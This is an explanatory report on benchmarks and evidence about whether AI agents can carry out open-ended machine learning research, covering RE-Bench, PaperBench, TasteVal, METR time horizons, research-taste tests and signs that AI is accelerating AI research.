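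A high score on a saturated benchmark doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can automate AI research. If models that can and models that can't both score about 98%, a score of 98% shouldn't change that estimate, however carefully they run the test. When agents won few medals on MLE-bench, a company could argue that a model too weak for Kaggle was probably too weak to automate AI research. Agents now win too many medals for that argument to work, so the company needs evidence from harder tests or from the model's everyday work. Anthropic says it is less confident than before that the risk from automated research is low, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated and partly because it sees early signs that AI may be accelerating its research.

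## How agents perform when more of the problem is left open

Agents on SWE-bench and MLE-bench are given a question and a measure of success. In other tests, agents make more of these decisions themselves, and in a few they choose the question. Such tests give more direct evidence of how well agents do research, but the more an agent decides, the harder it is to grade the result.

### Research problems that come with a score

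RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven problems in machine learning research, such as making code for a graphics processor run faster. Each comes with a starting solution and a score to improve. METR compared agents with 61 human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours, divided among several attempts. Tam and colleagues cite this pattern as a sign that agents still have trouble using long runs well.

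At least part of this result no longer holds for newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Agents also make better use of long runs than they did in 2024. For example, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built for Kaggle competitions kept improving for three days.

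In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write checklists with 8,316 items in total, and a language model marks the agent's work against them. The best agent in the first tests, in 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21%. On a smaller set of papers, doctoral students did better than the models. The agent has to work out how to build everything, but the paper supplies the question, the experiments and the expected findings.

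MLRC-Bench comes closer to requiring new methods. Jin and colleagues describe it as seven tasks from research competitions at machine learning conferences. The best agent in the original tests closed only 9.3% of the gap between a basic solution and the best human entry. That agent used a model from late 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Agents that run their own experiments against a score

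Some recent systems receive only a problem, a grader and a budget, and plan the whole series of experiments themselves. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works in rounds. One session of a coding agent reads the earlier results, searches the web and proposes several hypotheses. Separate sessions then test the hypotheses in parallel, without seeing each other's work, and a hidden grader scores every solution. The next round starts from a ranked list of all the solutions so far.

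The system set records on several problems:

| Task | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | EurekAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 26 circles into a square, with the largest total radius | about 2.634 | 2.635986 | 2.635999 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 | 0.380870 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.509730 | 1.502863 | 1.502861 |
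| Code for a graphics processor, running time | 2,096 µs | 2,248 µs | 2,005 µs |

The circle record cost less than $11 in model fees and beat the previous one by about five parts in a million. Nobody had to decide whether an improvement that small was worthwhile. Xin and colleagues expect it to become more common for people to choose directions and metrics and check validity while agents do most of the experimenting.

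They also cite a benchmark of 40 research tasks in ten fields, where the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex beat every specialised research system. This fits Claude Code's strong result on MLE-bench. Skill at searching for a higher score also seems to carry over between fields. The agent in *ScienceFlow*, which did well on MLE-bench, also matched or improved on published results for several mathematical optimisation problems.

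Tam and colleagues tested how much such an agent benefits from different kinds of memory. The agent makes up to 100 attempts at a task and sees its score after each one, but it can read only 32,000 tokens at a time. The baseline agent forgets its oldest attempts. The best alternative, called folding, keeps a short note on every attempt and lets the agent reopen the full record of any attempt. Folding beat the baseline with all three models tested, both on ten Kaggle competitions and on 50 tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors. A single running summary of the older attempts hardly helped, probably because it loses the details of each experiment over time.

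On the Kaggle tasks, folding raised the weakest model's score from 70.5 to 76.1, where 100 is the gold medal threshold. It raised the strongest model's score only from 93.2 to 94.7, though that model had less room to improve. The choice of model therefore affected scores more than the choice of memory method.

### Choosing the experiments

A poor result on MLE-bench may come from a bad idea, or from a good idea with a bug in the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next.

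The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so no Researcher can beat another by being a better programmer. A language model also checks each description before the Coder reads it, to make sure the Researcher hasn't left any research decisions to the Coder. A Researcher's success therefore depends mostly on its ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste.

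The eight tasks are secret so that future models can't learn them in training, but a similar one is public as an example. In this example, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. German has 1.21 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether that is worthwhile, how strictly to filter out spam, and in what order to train the model on the documents.

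Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100 processor. The Researcher receives a validation score for every submission, but the final result comes from a hidden test set.

For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's place, with the same Coder and the same limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

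Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

$$M = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach score } s},$$

where $s$ is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, then $M = 2$. The table gives averages over the tasks:

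| Researcher | $M$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | not given |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (seven tasks) | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is very probably more efficient than the best expert on tasks like these, but the margin could be anywhere from 15% to more than fourfold. The range is wide mainly because there are few tasks and results differ greatly between them. The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because their baseline is the best of several attempts while a model's figure is the average of six runs. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

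For the best models, $M$ has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, measured against the expert's, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold if scores rise more slowly towards the end of a run. For example, if an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that finishes only slightly ahead could have passed the expert's score in half the time. So an $M$ of 2.3 doesn't mean that results are 2.3 times as good.

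Opus 4.8 had about the same $M$ when the work was split (0.84) as when it did both jobs itself (0.80). The split therefore doesn't seem to have held it back, even though the Researcher never sees the code.

People still did some things better. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, which makes it easier to mistake luck for progress. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

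The researchers also had a language model label 540 of the models' submissions by how original they were. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known methods, and a few changed a method's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of those, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a method's structure. The tasks apparently reward skilful use of existing ideas, so they don't measure whether models or people are better at inventing new ones.

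### Hiding the measure of success

TasteVal normally supplies a validation score. To find out how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that gave the Researcher no validation data and no explanation of how the hidden score worked.

| Model | $M$ with the measure | $M$ without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the measure from the models at least halved their efficiency, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the measure, so the right-hand column also understates how well the models would do against people working under the same conditions.

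Both models responded by building their own test data in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the final result poorly. Opus 5.0, the newer model, was therefore better at devising a measure, which is one of the decisions that MLE-bench makes for the agent. But both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so there is no sign yet that newer models depend less on being given a measure.

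### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to put tasks of very different sizes on one scale. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 27 hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks, but its success rate would fall to 80% for tasks of just under seven hours.

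Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ widely in speed, and a systematic error as large as those differences would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a horizon of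 27 hours into 12 or 62.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

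Horizons are also much shorter on work that people assign in their jobs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the investor Ramez Naam's calculations from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, roughly 11 and 5 hours. Part of the difference may arise because employees can reject work that would pass an automatic test. But OpenAI says that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the checkable ones in METR's original set.

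### Tasks that resist scoring

METR's November report also includes a few tasks that no program can grade. In one, models design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

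Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. This is progress, but the tasks are too few and the ratings too coarse to fit a reliable trend.

### Choosing the question

Several groups have tried to measure whether models can tell a promising research idea from a poor one. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE, which is separate from TasteVal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers rated them. The benchmark has 92 pairs of these proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Guessing would get 50% right. Claude Fable 5 got 60% with maximum reasoning and 48% with little reasoning. With only 92 pairs, 60% is about two standard errors above guessing, so this is weak evidence that the model shares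 the researchers' judgement at all.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. Instead of asking for opinions, they compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions about as well as people did, but were far worse than people at anticipating the concrete approaches. A model scores well on this measure by predicting what researchers will do, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against it.

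Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Although the field and method are quite different from TasteVal's, both results suggest that models are strong at planning an investigation once someone has decided what to investigate.

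### Papers and proofs

Agents can also produce complete research papers. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers written by a later version of the system to a workshop at a machine learning conference. Reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and people at Sakana had chosen the three papers they thought best.

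In January 2026, Hall and Myers explored whether AI could do the mechanical part of writing a political science paper: collecting the data, running the analysis and writing up the results. By November, they wrote, the task felt "almost trivial".

They regard mathematics as the most notable case of AI moving on to harder research. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample.

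Such results are beyond nearly all human researchers, so a fixed target doesn't make a task easy. But mathematics has an unusually good test of success, the proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. A proof checker accepted a formal version of Claude's argument, and about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code for such a check. People had already chosen the problems, and a checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

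### Whether the gap is closing

The strongest evidence that AI is becoming useful across the whole research process comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its work. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast in the past year as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for this speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times.

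Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Models improve through more computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

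$$\sqrt{L \times K}.$$

With $K$ unchanged, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. This is a rough model, and a different balance between labour and computing would change the answer considerably. The estimate also describes people working with AI, and those people may still be choosing the questions.

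Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published measure of progress is a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI has found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

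The same index provides the nearest thing to a test of whether benchmark scores predict research ability. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's $M$ against its score on the index and found a close fit, with $M$ doubling for every 4.6 points since December 2025. But the models come from different years, so the fit doesn't show that the higher-scoring of two models released in the same month would also be the better researcher. The index is also much broader than SWE-bench or MLE-bench.

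The opposite conclusion, that agents remain far behind on open-ended work, depends on unreliable graders. When researchers first rated the proposals for TASTE, other researchers agreed with their preferences only 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Discussing the ratings and keeping only the confident ones raised agreement to 68%. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the final benchmark 77% of the time, so Fable 5's 60% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

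Using language models as graders doesn't solve the problem. In the MLRC-Bench study, ideas that a language model rated as more innovative did not reliably perform better when agents carried them out. Poor grading can make an agent look better or worse than it is. It can also hide progress, because random grading errors make the scores of good and bad agents more similar.
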